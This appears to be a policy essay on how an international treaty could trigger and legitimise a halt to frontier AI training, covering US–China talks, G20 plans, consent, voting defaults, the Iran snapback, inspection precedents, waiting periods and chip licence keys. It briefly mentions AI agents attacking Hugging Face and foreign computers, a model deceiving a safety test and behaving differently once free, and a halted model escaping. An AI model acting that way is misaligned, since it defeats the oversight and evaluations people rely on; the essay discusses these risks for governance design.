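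The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, took different positions. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted each government to build its own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. The day before the session, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Each government's position suits its place in the race, though both may also believe what they said. If those positions held, the United States would veto a draft resolution for a halt.

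### The US–China channel and dialogue

Washington and Beijing have gone further on AI with each other than either has in the Council. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two countries' trade negotiators, held the first session of an AI dialogue during talks on 20–23 September. After the summit that followed, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a second session by November.

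InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents but did not say when it would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. A halt trigger would also have to specify these things. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason for an alert. He adds that each government would first need a domestic rule making its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

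An alert about a hospital that has already shut down would come late for a halt, and the governments cannot warn each other about something neither knows, as in the week before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Still, a shared threshold for alerts would be the first agreement between the two governments on what counts as a serious AI event, and it would commit each side to much less than an agreement to stop.

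Expectations for the autumn were limited. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing models and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump had more room to allow talks because he was confident in the American lead. If so, talks may be easiest when a president feels secure in his country's lead, which is also when he sees the least reason to halt.

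Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In the same week Trump's government tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

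The two governments then set the second session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, neither appeared to have published a result or confirmed that the session took place. The channel therefore still had no public threshold for an alert. A joint decision to halt requires both governments to recognise the same danger at the same time, and so far they have no public definition of an incident.

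### The G20

The G20, a forum of the largest economies, includes the United States, China and most of the states that matter for chips. It decides by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so it could negotiate a standby agreement but would be poorly suited to triggering a halt. In late 2026 two approaches to AI compete within it.

The United States, which chairs the G20 this year, has already won support for light regulation of AI. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that every member, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles in September. The principles advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. The leaders are due to adopt them at their summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi also plan to meet. A halt treaty with its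 own conference or inspectorate would contradict that advice, though the principles would not prevent anyone from signing one.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to pursue an international AI safety pact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report from early December, describes a plan based on four principles of oversight and slowed by internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Burnham offers Britain as a go-between for Washington and Beijing, relying on the work of its AI Security Institute. ПРАЙМ's *Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20* (2026) reports that he concedes a framework acceptable to both will be hard to draw up.

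Burnham is seeking common standards, not a halt, but his pact could give the parties an agreed test result to vote on, which every voting rule in the table assumes they will have. The leaders will not meet to approve the pact until 27 November 2027, in Manchester. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown about eightfold by then.

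## Whether consent given in advance makes a halt legitimate

A government that ratifies a standby agreement accepts a halt without knowing when it will come or whose companies it will stop. On the day of activation, the same government may oppose it. Anyone who defends an automatic or delegated trigger therefore has to explain why the earlier signature still counts. The usual argument runs as follows:

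1. The parties agreed to the trigger freely and knew what they were agreeing to.
2. Agreement to a rule covers its later applications, including unwelcome ones.
3. The activation followed the rule.
4. So the halt is legitimate for every party, even if none of them voted for it.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes an institution's right to rule from a widespread belief that it has that right. The argument above concerns the right, but a halt would also need the belief. *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) describes the function of legitimacy as securing voluntary compliance with unwelcome decisions, and a halt would be very unwelcome to some parties.

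### What a signature covers

The second premise is familiar from private life, where a club member who agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even one she thinks silly. Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason, because it doesn't depend on whether the rule is a good one. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, similarly distinguishes general from specific consent. A state gives general consent when it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over future disputes in general, and specific consent when it agrees to submit one particular dispute. Ratifying a standby agreement is general consent.

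In 1946 the United States gave the International Court of Justice general consent to hear cases against it and promised six months' notice before ending that consent. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued over American support for rebels there, the United States tried to exclude Central American disputes with immediate effect. The Court held it to the notice period and ruled against it in 1986. By then the United States had stopped taking part in the case and withdrawn its general consent. Its earlier consent was legally binding, but it did not make the United States comply with the ruling.

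An institution can also go further than its members agreed to when they joined. The 1946 whaling treaty was meant to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. In 1982 its commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop all commercial whaling. The majority included several countries without whaling industries that had joined in the preceding years. Whaling states could argue with some justice that they had agreed to manage an industry, not to close it. The treaty let them opt out of the ban, and Norway did. Japan left the commission in 2019.

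Updates to an AI treaty's threshold could cause the same problem. A fixed number would soon be out of date, but each change by a panel or a Director-General would move the treaty further from what the parties signed. Thomas (2013) argues in *Legitimacy and International Law* that this kind of delegation has separated international power from the will of states, and that such power therefore needs some justification beyond consent. The parties could narrow the gap by ratifying a range of permitted changes, for example by letting the panel lower the limit by up to a factor of ten a year.

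### How much the parties knew

Consent to a halt in 2030 is not worthless just because nobody can know today what the halt would stop. People buy insurance and sign employment contracts without knowing how things will turn out. Ignorance can even make an agreement fairer, because if no government knows whether it will be ahead or behind when the trigger fires, each has a reason to choose terms it could accept in either position. But the United States and China have a fair idea of their positions now, so this argument only weakly supports a treaty between them.

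The more serious difficulty is that AI keeps changing after states consent. If task lengths keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 33,000-fold in five years. A government that accepted a halt when models could do a day's work may face one when they run much of its economy. Its estimates of the harm from an unneeded halt and from a missed alarm will both be out of date. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could reaffirm a treaty periodically to keep their consent current. Annual renewal would suit AI better than the five-yearly reviews common in arms control. But a state that expected an alarm could decline to renew, so the treaty would have to bind each party until any pending finding is resolved.

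Treaty law does recognise that circumstances change, though the exception is narrow. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may withdraw from a treaty or suspend it because of a fundamental change only if

- the parties did not foresee the change,
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and
- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

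A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

In the leading case, Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube and in 1992 terminated the 1977 treaty behind it, citing the end of communism, poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument in 1997, reasoning in part that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had provisions for adapting to them. A state that cited rapid AI progress as an unforeseen change would have an even weaker case, because the parties would have written the treaty expecting it.

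A state might have a better claim if the treaty assumed that frontier training needs large clusters, and someone then found a way to do it on a few ordinary computers. A duty to monitor several hundred data centres would become a duty to monitor millions of homes and offices, which a court might well consider a radical transformation. Even then, the state would normally have to give three months' notice and, if another party objected, seek a settlement before acting, so the clause would be of no use to a government that wanted to escape a one-month halt.

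The Convention also has rules similar to informed consent. A state can contest its consent if it was mistaken about a fact essential to that consent, or if another party induced it to sign by fraud. The mistake has to concern something the state believed to exist when the treaty was concluded, so a wrong forecast does not count. If a government negotiated the threshold while hiding what its laboratories had already built, the others could argue that they never validly agreed to it.

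### Successors and legislatures

A treaty still binds a state after its government changes, and the new government cannot use domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. In practice, though, the new government can often withdraw. President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan on a year's notice without asking the Senate, which had approved it, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on a challenge by senators. Congress can also override a treaty in American courts by passing a later statute.

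One could object to a government binding its successors on something this important, but governments do so constantly through public debt and long-term alliances. A halt commitment that every new government could drop without consequence would hardly deter a developer planning several years ahead. Declining to agree on a halt can bind successors even more tightly, because a later government can lift a halt but cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model that people have copied around the world.

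Legislatures have a better complaint, because new rules can bind a country without their agreement. Under several treaties that Bodansky cites, including those on endangered species and chemical weapons, changes to technical annexes take effect unless a state objects, and the executive usually decides whether to object. A compute threshold could easily end up in such an annex. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve the treaty, but an official could then lower the limit a thousandfold without their involvement. A ratified range would help here too, because the legislature would have voted on the lowest limit the panel could set.

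van Rooyen, in a doctoral thesis on state consent, argues that a state's agreement is not enough unless the individuals within the state have authorised it, arguably through democratic deliberation. Buchanan and Keohane take a similar view. A government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy of its own to pass on, so its signature can't confer any. If they are right, the consent of Beijing, without which a halt would fail, contributes nothing to its legitimacy in the moral sense. They reject the opposite demand, that every state must consent, because it would let any tyranny deny legitimacy to a valuable institution. They treat the continuing consent of democratic states as normally necessary but never sufficient.

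### Those who never signed

A treaty creates no legal duties for states outside it, but a halt would still affect them. A hospital in Kenya or a software firm in Brazil that was counting on next year's model would not get it. Smaller states might also sign without much choice. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy's membership of the World Trade Organization is really voluntary, given the disadvantages of staying out. The same doubt would apply to joining an AI treaty if the countries that control chip production sold chips only to its members.

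People who would lose from a halt they never agreed to can object that they had no say, but the same objection applies to the training that the halt would stop. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observes that democratic decisions in one country regularly harm people in another who had no say in them, and gives the example of German interest rates raising French unemployment. A company makes this kind of decision when it starts a frontier training run. If the run is dangerous, people in every country bear the risk, and none of them voted for it. Kenya consented to neither the halt nor the training, so the lack of consent cannot by itself decide between them.

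Companies obey their own governments and don't consent to treaties themselves. Scharpf argues in a later paper that individuals and firms comply with a rule because their national government is legitimate, wherever the rule originated. OpenAI would stop because American law required it to. Whether it should be compensated is a separate question. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear reactors in 2010, then set closing dates in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster. Its constitutional court largely upheld the closures but found that the companies deserved compensation for some of what they had spent in reliance on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

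Advance consent has an advantage over a vote in the middle of a crisis because it gives companies notice. Once a standby agreement is public, a company that starts a large training run knows that someone may stop it, and it can plan for the risk or keep the run small. It would have a weaker claim to compensation than a company whose government had adopted the halt only that week.

### Who answers for a number

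In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of Covid-19, England's exam regulator used a formula to set school-leavers' grades. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. After four days of protest the government dropped the formula, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson later blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of the regulator resigned, and the most senior civil servant in the education department lost his job. The minister who had asked for the system stayed in his post for another year.

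Nobody had decided any single pupil's grade, so each person involved could blame someone else. An automatic AI halt that turned out to be unnecessary would probably lead to the same kind of argument. Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into standards that officials must meet, information about whether they met them, and the power to penalize them if they did not. An automatic trigger provides a standard, because its threshold is public, and it provides information if outsiders can repeat the test. But there is nobody to penalize, since the drafters may have retired and the evaluators only measured what the treaty told them to.

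A treaty could make a committee responsible in advance for the threshold that triggers a halt. It could require the committee to publish its reasons each year for keeping or changing the threshold, and allow the parties to dismiss members who had ignored evidence that the indicator no longer worked. The committee would be accountable for the threshold but not for any individual halt. That division is fair because once the indicator crosses the threshold, it is too late to argue about where the threshold should have been set.

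Buchanan and Keohane would ask for more. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. An AI body could likewise be fully accountable to Washington and Beijing while everyone else bore the consequences. To prevent this kind of narrow accountability, they want outsiders to be able to challenge who holds an institution to account and by what standard, which requires the institution to publish more information than its official overseers request.

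### Declaring a halt and running it

A halt would also give someone the power to control access to the data centres, grant exemptions and decide when training could resume, which could tempt them to declare an emergency that doesn't exist. In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), a comparison of emergency powers across constitutions, John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino look to the Roman Republic for a way to limit this temptation. The Senate judged whether there was an emergency, a consul appointed a dictator, and the dictator held his powers for no more than six months. The people who declared the emergency did not gain the powers, so they had less reason to declare a false one.

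According to *State of Emergency* (2024), about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which mainly set out who may declare an emergency, when, and who then holds which powers. Sometimes the person who declares the emergency also gains the powers, as an American president does after declaring a national emergency. In 2019 President Trump did this to pay for a border wall, then vetoed Congress's resolution to end the emergency.

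*International authority and the emergency problematique* describes cases in which international organisations also used a crisis to widen their own discretion and curtail the rights of those subject to them. The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares carries the same risk, because one agency both orders a pause and decides when it ends. An automatic trigger tied to a meter separates these roles most cleanly, because a meter gains no power when it starts a halt. With a delegated trigger, the official who declares the halt could hand control of it to a body that had no part in the finding.

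The danger also exists within states. A government that orders its companies to stop has thousands of idle chips on its territory and perhaps a military project that could use them. Inspectors from other parties would have to monitor those chips, and the national agency that declares compliance should not be the agency that wants to use them.

Separating the roles may be a weaker safeguard than the Roman example suggests. In *Roman Dictatorship*, van den Berge argues that informal restraints held dictators back more than formal legal limits did. The republic's customs discouraged dictators from overstaying, and an AI agency set up next year would have no such customs. Separation also achieves little if the same two governments control both bodies.

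### One halt, three triggers

Suppose a company in country A is three weeks from completing a training run when a test raises an alarm. On the invented figures used earlier, one alarm makes the danger 27% likely. Country A thinks missing a real danger is only twice as bad as an unneeded halt, so it would halt only if the danger were at least 33% likely. The other parties would halt at 5%. Suppose also that there are three possible treaties, identical except for the trigger. Under each, the halt begins that evening, and A has to stop its own company.

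Under the first treaty, the alarm activates the halt automatically. Because A agreed to the test, it can't fairly complain that the result is inconvenient. It can complain if the evaluators departed from the agreed method, or if A had shown that the test no longer tracked danger and the others had refused to change it. It can also object that nobody heard its case, since the alarm would trigger the halt even if the run was meant for drug discovery and its developer had taken unusual precautions.

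Under a delegated trigger, a Director-General declares the halt. State A can submit evidence, demand her reasons, and accuse her if she is biased or captured. Its best complaint is that the treaty told her to act on "unacceptable risk" without defining it. Whether a 27% risk is unacceptable depends on how much worse she thinks a missed alarm is than a false one, and the parties never agreed on a ratio. She treated a missed alarm as 20 times worse, while A would have said twice. A can fairly say that it only delegated a judgement about the model, and that her decision depended on her values.

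Under the third, the parties vote and A loses. A had a hearing and a ballot, but these may not be the strongest basis for accepting the result. Some of those who voted against it would gain from stopping its company even if the model were harmless, and A cannot tell whether they voted out of fear or self-interest. A also voted against this halt, and the decision binds it only because it had earlier accepted the voting rule.

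Majority voting also relies on advance consent, because it can bind a state that votes against a halt. Only a veto or a unanimity rule would require that state's agreement at the time, and either would let it block any halt. People who object to automatic triggers because nobody consents to the particular activation should have the same objection to majority voting.

Good drafting can meet some of these complaints better than others. The parties could renew the test every year and give A a quick review after the meter triggers a halt. They could write a ratio or a probability into the Director-General's mandate, though they would have to agree on one. The complaint about motives is the hardest to meet. Excluding states with an interest in the outcome would not work, because every state has one, either in its own AI industry or in the products of other states' industries.

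### Results that nobody can see

A halt might be legitimate without consent if it did enough good. Scharpf's 1998 paper distinguishes two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, so people should obey a decision because it expresses their own preferences. Output legitimacy comes from results, so people should obey a decision because it solves a problem they could not solve separately. The two can conflict. Consensus gives a decision strong input legitimacy, on the Roman maxim that no one who consents is wronged, but when interests diverge, seeking consensus may prevent any effective solution.

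Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. On that view, a halt that prevented a catastrophe would have a claim on everyone, including those who never signed.

It is hard to find out whether a halt prevented a disaster. Suppose the probability that the model is dangerous is 27% before the halt, the halt works, and a quiet year follows. A working halt would produce a quiet year even if the model was dangerous, and a harmless model would have produced one anyway. Since the quiet year is equally likely in both cases, by Bayes' rule the probability is still 27%. The quiet year therefore supports neither the opponents, who will say that the halt wasted a year, nor the supporters, who will say that it saved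 the world.

The argument over the millennium bug went much the same way. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion to stop older computers from failing on 1 January 2000, and little went wrong. Some took this as proof that the money was well spent, others as proof that the threat had been exaggerated. They could at least compare countries, and some that had spent much less also had few problems. A worldwide AI halt would leave no country outside it for comparison. The effects of the Montreal Protocol are easier to judge because scientists can measure the ozone layer's recovery.

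Failure, however, would be obvious to everyone if a halted model escaped or an attack went ahead regardless. Bodansky suggests that an institution may not need to be notably successful to be legitimate, but that abject failure undermines its legitimacy. The results of an AI halt could discredit the treaty but could hardly ever vindicate it, so output legitimacy alone is a poor foundation for the treaty.

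Evaluators could still gather some evidence during a halt by studying, under tight security, the model that set off the alarm and running the slow tests there was no time for earlier. If they found that it could not do what the first test indicated, the estimate would fall well below 27% and the halt could end early. Over several halts, the parties would also learn how often the alarm was wrong. This method works for a dangerous capability that somebody can demonstrate, but less well for a fear that the model will behave differently once it is free, because a model that deceived the first test may deceive the next.

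For the rest, people would have to judge the institution by how it behaves. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this throughput legitimacy, meaning the openness, efficiency and accountability of the process between participation and results. Buchanan and Keohane explain that it can stand in for results because outsiders often can't tell whether an institution works, but they can see whether it discloses the information they would need to find out. They compare an institution that withholds this information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet, and whose customers are right to assume the worst.

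An AI body could not publish all its evidence, since a full account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen would help others make it too. It could show the evidence to reviewers chosen by each party, including A, and publish their conclusions and any dissent. If it refused, A would have grounds to doubt the halt despite having signed the treaty. A month without incident would not establish that a halt should continue, so the treaty would need to make the halt lapse unless the parties renewed it. Their advance consent would then have to justify only the first few weeks.

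## Triggers that combine the three methods

A halt that starts without a vote but lapses unless the parties vote to renew it combines two triggers. Drafters can mix an indicator, an official's decision and a vote in many ways, but the most important choice is the default, which is whether governments must vote to start a halt or vote to stop one. The same governments with the same opinions can end up with opposite results depending on which rule applies.

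### A vote to start or a vote to stop

This example uses the five hypothetical parties from the comparison of voting rules, each with one vote. One big power wants a halt once the probability of danger reaches 5%, the European Union at 10%, Britain at 15%, Japan at 20% and the other big power at 60%. The table shows how likely the danger must be before training stops and stays stopped.

| Votes required | If the parties must vote to start the halt | If the parties must vote to stop the halt |
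|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 of 5 | 20% | 10% |
| All 5 | 60% | 5% |

If everyone votes and a bare majority decides, the default makes no difference. With a higher threshold, the two rules can give different results. If all five governments must agree to start a halt, the most reluctant one decides, and if all five must agree to stop a halt, the most eager one decides. Governments also abstain, stall or wait for instructions from home, which makes the default outcome more likely. The oil treaty's drafters used this when they required about three-quarters of the members to object before the Board could stop the cuts.

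States have set defaults in both directions elsewhere:

| Arrangement | Result if nobody votes | Votes needed to change that result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2015–25 | The sanctions return | 9 of 15, with no veto | 30 days |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rulings | The ruling stands | Every member, including the winner | 60 days |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 | 12 hours |
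| Nuclear test ban inspection | No inspection | 30 of 51 | 96 hours |

### The snapback on Iran

In July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme and opened the way to lifting UN sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. To prevent this, Resolution 2231 let any state in the deal notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could veto. If it didn't pass one, the old sanctions came back, and no member could veto their return. Diplomats called this procedure the snapback.

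The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the Iran nuclear deal. It argued that the Security Council resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president declined to act on the notice. When the United States announced a month later that sanctions were back in force, almost every government ignored the announcement.

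Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, started the 30-day process on 28 August 2025 (Daily Sabah, 2025, *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay*). On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions relief. Four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained. The draft needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without a veto (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). On 26 September a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the arrangement by six months failed by the same margin. By the Western governments' account, the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September.

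The reversed vote was decisive because Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed sanctions under the ordinary rule, even with the nine votes needed to impose them.

But the losing side did not accept the result. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain's representative said that the resolution required only a notice from a participant to start the process. Russia's representative saw no legal, political or procedural grounds for the notice and called the three European states themselves "chronic violators" of the deal. China's representative blamed the American withdrawal, which had left Iran with less reason to comply. A week later Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council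 Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). In his view the whole resolution would expire on 18 October. Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions "null and void". After that date, Iran, Russia and China told the UN in a joint letter that the resolution had ended.

Russia and China had voted for this rule in 2015, so the case is a fairly direct test of consent given in advance. Their consent was enough to bring the sanctions back on paper, but it did not persuade them to enforce the sanctions. Resolution 2231 made this outcome more likely because it gave no court or official the power to decide whether a notice was valid. The weight of opinion on the Council settled that question in 2020, but it remained unsettled in 2025. An AI halt could end up in the same position, with Washington treating it as binding and Beijing as void, or the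 reverse.

The three governments also faced a deadline, because their right to restore the sanctions would have lapsed on 18 October 2025 and they had to start the 30 days by about 18 September to use it. Drafters who give an AI trigger an expiry date should expect the same rush, because a party with a half-formed suspicion has more reason to use the trigger in the last month before it expires than a year earlier.

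The 30 days gave the governments time to bargain. The three European states offered to extend the arrangement if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed negotiations. By France's account, the talks involved Iran's president and broke down partly over the location of 450 kilograms of the enriched uranium. A 30-day countdown suits sanctions because little changes in a month, but with AI, developers would know they had 30 days to finish their training runs. A halt treaty that copied the snapback would therefore have to stop the chips before holding the vote.

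### Rulings and inspections

The WTO reverses the vote more completely. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it, because the members adopted rulings by consensus. Now the members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, which has never happened.

The WTO's drafters reversed the vote on rulings but still required consensus to appoint judges to the Appellate Body. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now block the ruling by appealing, because the ruling has no force while the appeal is pending and the Appellate Body can't hear it. An AI treaty with a reversed vote would have the same gap if the Director-General's office were empty. The treaty could close the gap by letting the outgoing Director-General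 serve until the parties appoint a successor.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The Council has 41 members, so 31 must object. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both have seats, 39 members remain, and on a literal reading any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by refusing to object. The Council may go on debating, but the debate must not delay the inspectors.

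Since the convention took effect in 1997, no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that a state can take the gentler step of asking another for an explanation and get an answer within 10 days. Requesting an inspection is also risky, because inspectors who arrive after a violator has cleaned up will seem to clear it, and the accused state can demand an inspection in return. As with the oil treaty, the strong default remains untested because nobody has taken the step that would start it.

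The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty argued over the same choice, which they called a green light or a red light. Under a green light, inspectors need the Executive Council's approval before they go, and under a red light they go unless the Council stops them. China wanted inspections to be hard to start, and in a late bargain with the United States it won a green light with a high voting threshold. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block one by abstaining.

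Once an inspection has begun, the default is to continue. The inspectors report within 25 days and carry on unless 26 members vote to stop them. After 60 days the default is to stop, and the inspectors need 26 votes to continue for up to 70 more days. Changing the default between stages in this way is probably the closest precedent for a staged AI halt. The procedure is untested because the treaty has never entered into force. Several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

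### Majorities that rise with each renewal

A rule that requires renewal may be weaker than it looks, because governments can renew out of habit. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparative study of constitutional design, describes how the annual renewal by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, has become routine.

In 2004 the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed rules for emergencies declared after terrorist attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two, after which a majority of Congress would have to approve the emergency powers for two months. Renewing them for another two months would take 60% of the votes, the next renewal 70%, and every later one 80%. A president with a loyal majority could start an emergency, but a small minority could soon end it by voting against renewal. South Africa's constitution has a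 milder version. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it by up to three months, and each further extension takes 60%.

A similar rule for the five parties in the table might require three votes for the first renewal, four for the second and all five after that. The probability of danger needed to continue the halt would rise from 15% to 20% and then to 60%. After two renewals, the most reluctant big power could end the halt by itself.

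Ackerman's rule suits dangers that fade, as in the weeks after an attack, and governments that gain power from the emergency. It suits a halt to AI training poorly, because the danger may grow. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, so evidence that justified a halt in month two might justify it more strongly in month eight, when the rule makes it hardest to renew. But a long halt costs more, and without the rule the states that gain from it would renew it out of habit, as the Knesset renews Israel's state of emergency. The parties could compromise by raising the required majority only while a halt rests on the original evidence, and returning to a simple majority if a new test confirms the danger. They could also cap the required majority at four votes of five, so that no single government could end the halt.

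### Waiting periods

Amodei has proposed that American law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successors. Mynavi News (2026) reports that the wait would apply to frontier models whose abilities have risen sharply. It would start when training ends, without any finding of danger. Nobody would have to accuse anybody, which removes the obstacle that seems to have kept the challenge inspection and the oil-sharing system unused. An agency would have to act only if it wanted more time.

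If each generation of models helps to build the next, the wait keeps successive generations at least that far apart, however fast the AI works. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself would allow 26. A 14-day wait makes little difference while a new generation still takes months to develop, but it would matter if AI cut the work to a few weeks, as Amodei fears. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

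Anthropic's trial also exempts safety and security research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research is exempt and which counts as capabilities work, and that outsiders cannot check when it planned to start a training run or when it actually starts. An agency with inspectors would answer much of this, as long as it did not depend on the companies' own paperwork. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and writes that Anthropic has already prepared one safety framework for California's law and kept another for its real decisions. A developer could also try to stay below the threshold by improving its models in many small steps, each too small to count.

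The wait limits how a developer uses a finished model but does not stop it from training a bigger one by other means. Another of Amodei's five principles covers part of that gap. Mynavi News reports that this principle would let the authorities block a model's training or deployment if the model reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security measures. This combines an automatic trigger with a delegated one, since reaching the capability level makes a standard apply and an official judges whether the developer has met it. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts still think the package would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

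A standby agreement could also use the waiting period in ordinary times. Every new frontier model would go through it, inspectors would test the model during that period, and a bad result would lead to a wider halt. Evaluators would then no longer have to test a model while the developer was already building on it.

### Keys to each other's data centres

Under all of these arrangements, governments still have to carry out the result, and Russia showed in 2025 that a government can easily refuse. Some researchers propose building the default into the chips. Finke describes schemes in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any party can halt development by withholding its key. He assumes in his own analysis that no such system exists.

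In one possible version, a secure processor sits next to each AI chip, and the chip runs only with a digital licence that expires after, say, a week. Each party signs new licences with its own secret key, and the chips run for another week only if every party signs. If one refuses, the licences expire everywhere without a vote, inspector or court order. This is the snapback on a seven-day cycle, with enforcement built into the hardware.

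Parties could also make the licence valid with some signatures missing. Suppose there are five parties that decide independently. Each has a 60% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency, and a 5% chance of refusing without good reason in any quiet year. If one refusal is enough to stop the chips, the chance of a needless stop in a quiet year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chances of a stop in an emergency, or under a rule that requires more refusals, can be calculated in the same way.

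| Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of a needless stop in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.1% |
| All 5 | 8% | Almost none |

With these invented figures, requiring a second refusal cuts needless stops to a tenth and lowers reliability by only eight percentage points. But states don't decide independently. In a dispute over Taiwan, the United States and Japan might refuse together, so two allies could stop China's chips whenever they liked. If the rule required one refusal from each side, either side could veto a halt, which the keys were meant to prevent.

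The larger objection is that a state would be giving a rival the power to shut off computers on which its own hospitals, banks and perhaps army depend. Engineers might be able to limit what the rival could shut off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes limits on the connections between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links and a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry enough data for a model to answer users in text, but not enough for thousands of groups to train a model together efficiently. The secure processors discussed in the paper could control which other chips a chip may connect to. A licence could therefore cover the connections instead of the chips, so that a refusal would stop large training runs and leave existing services running.

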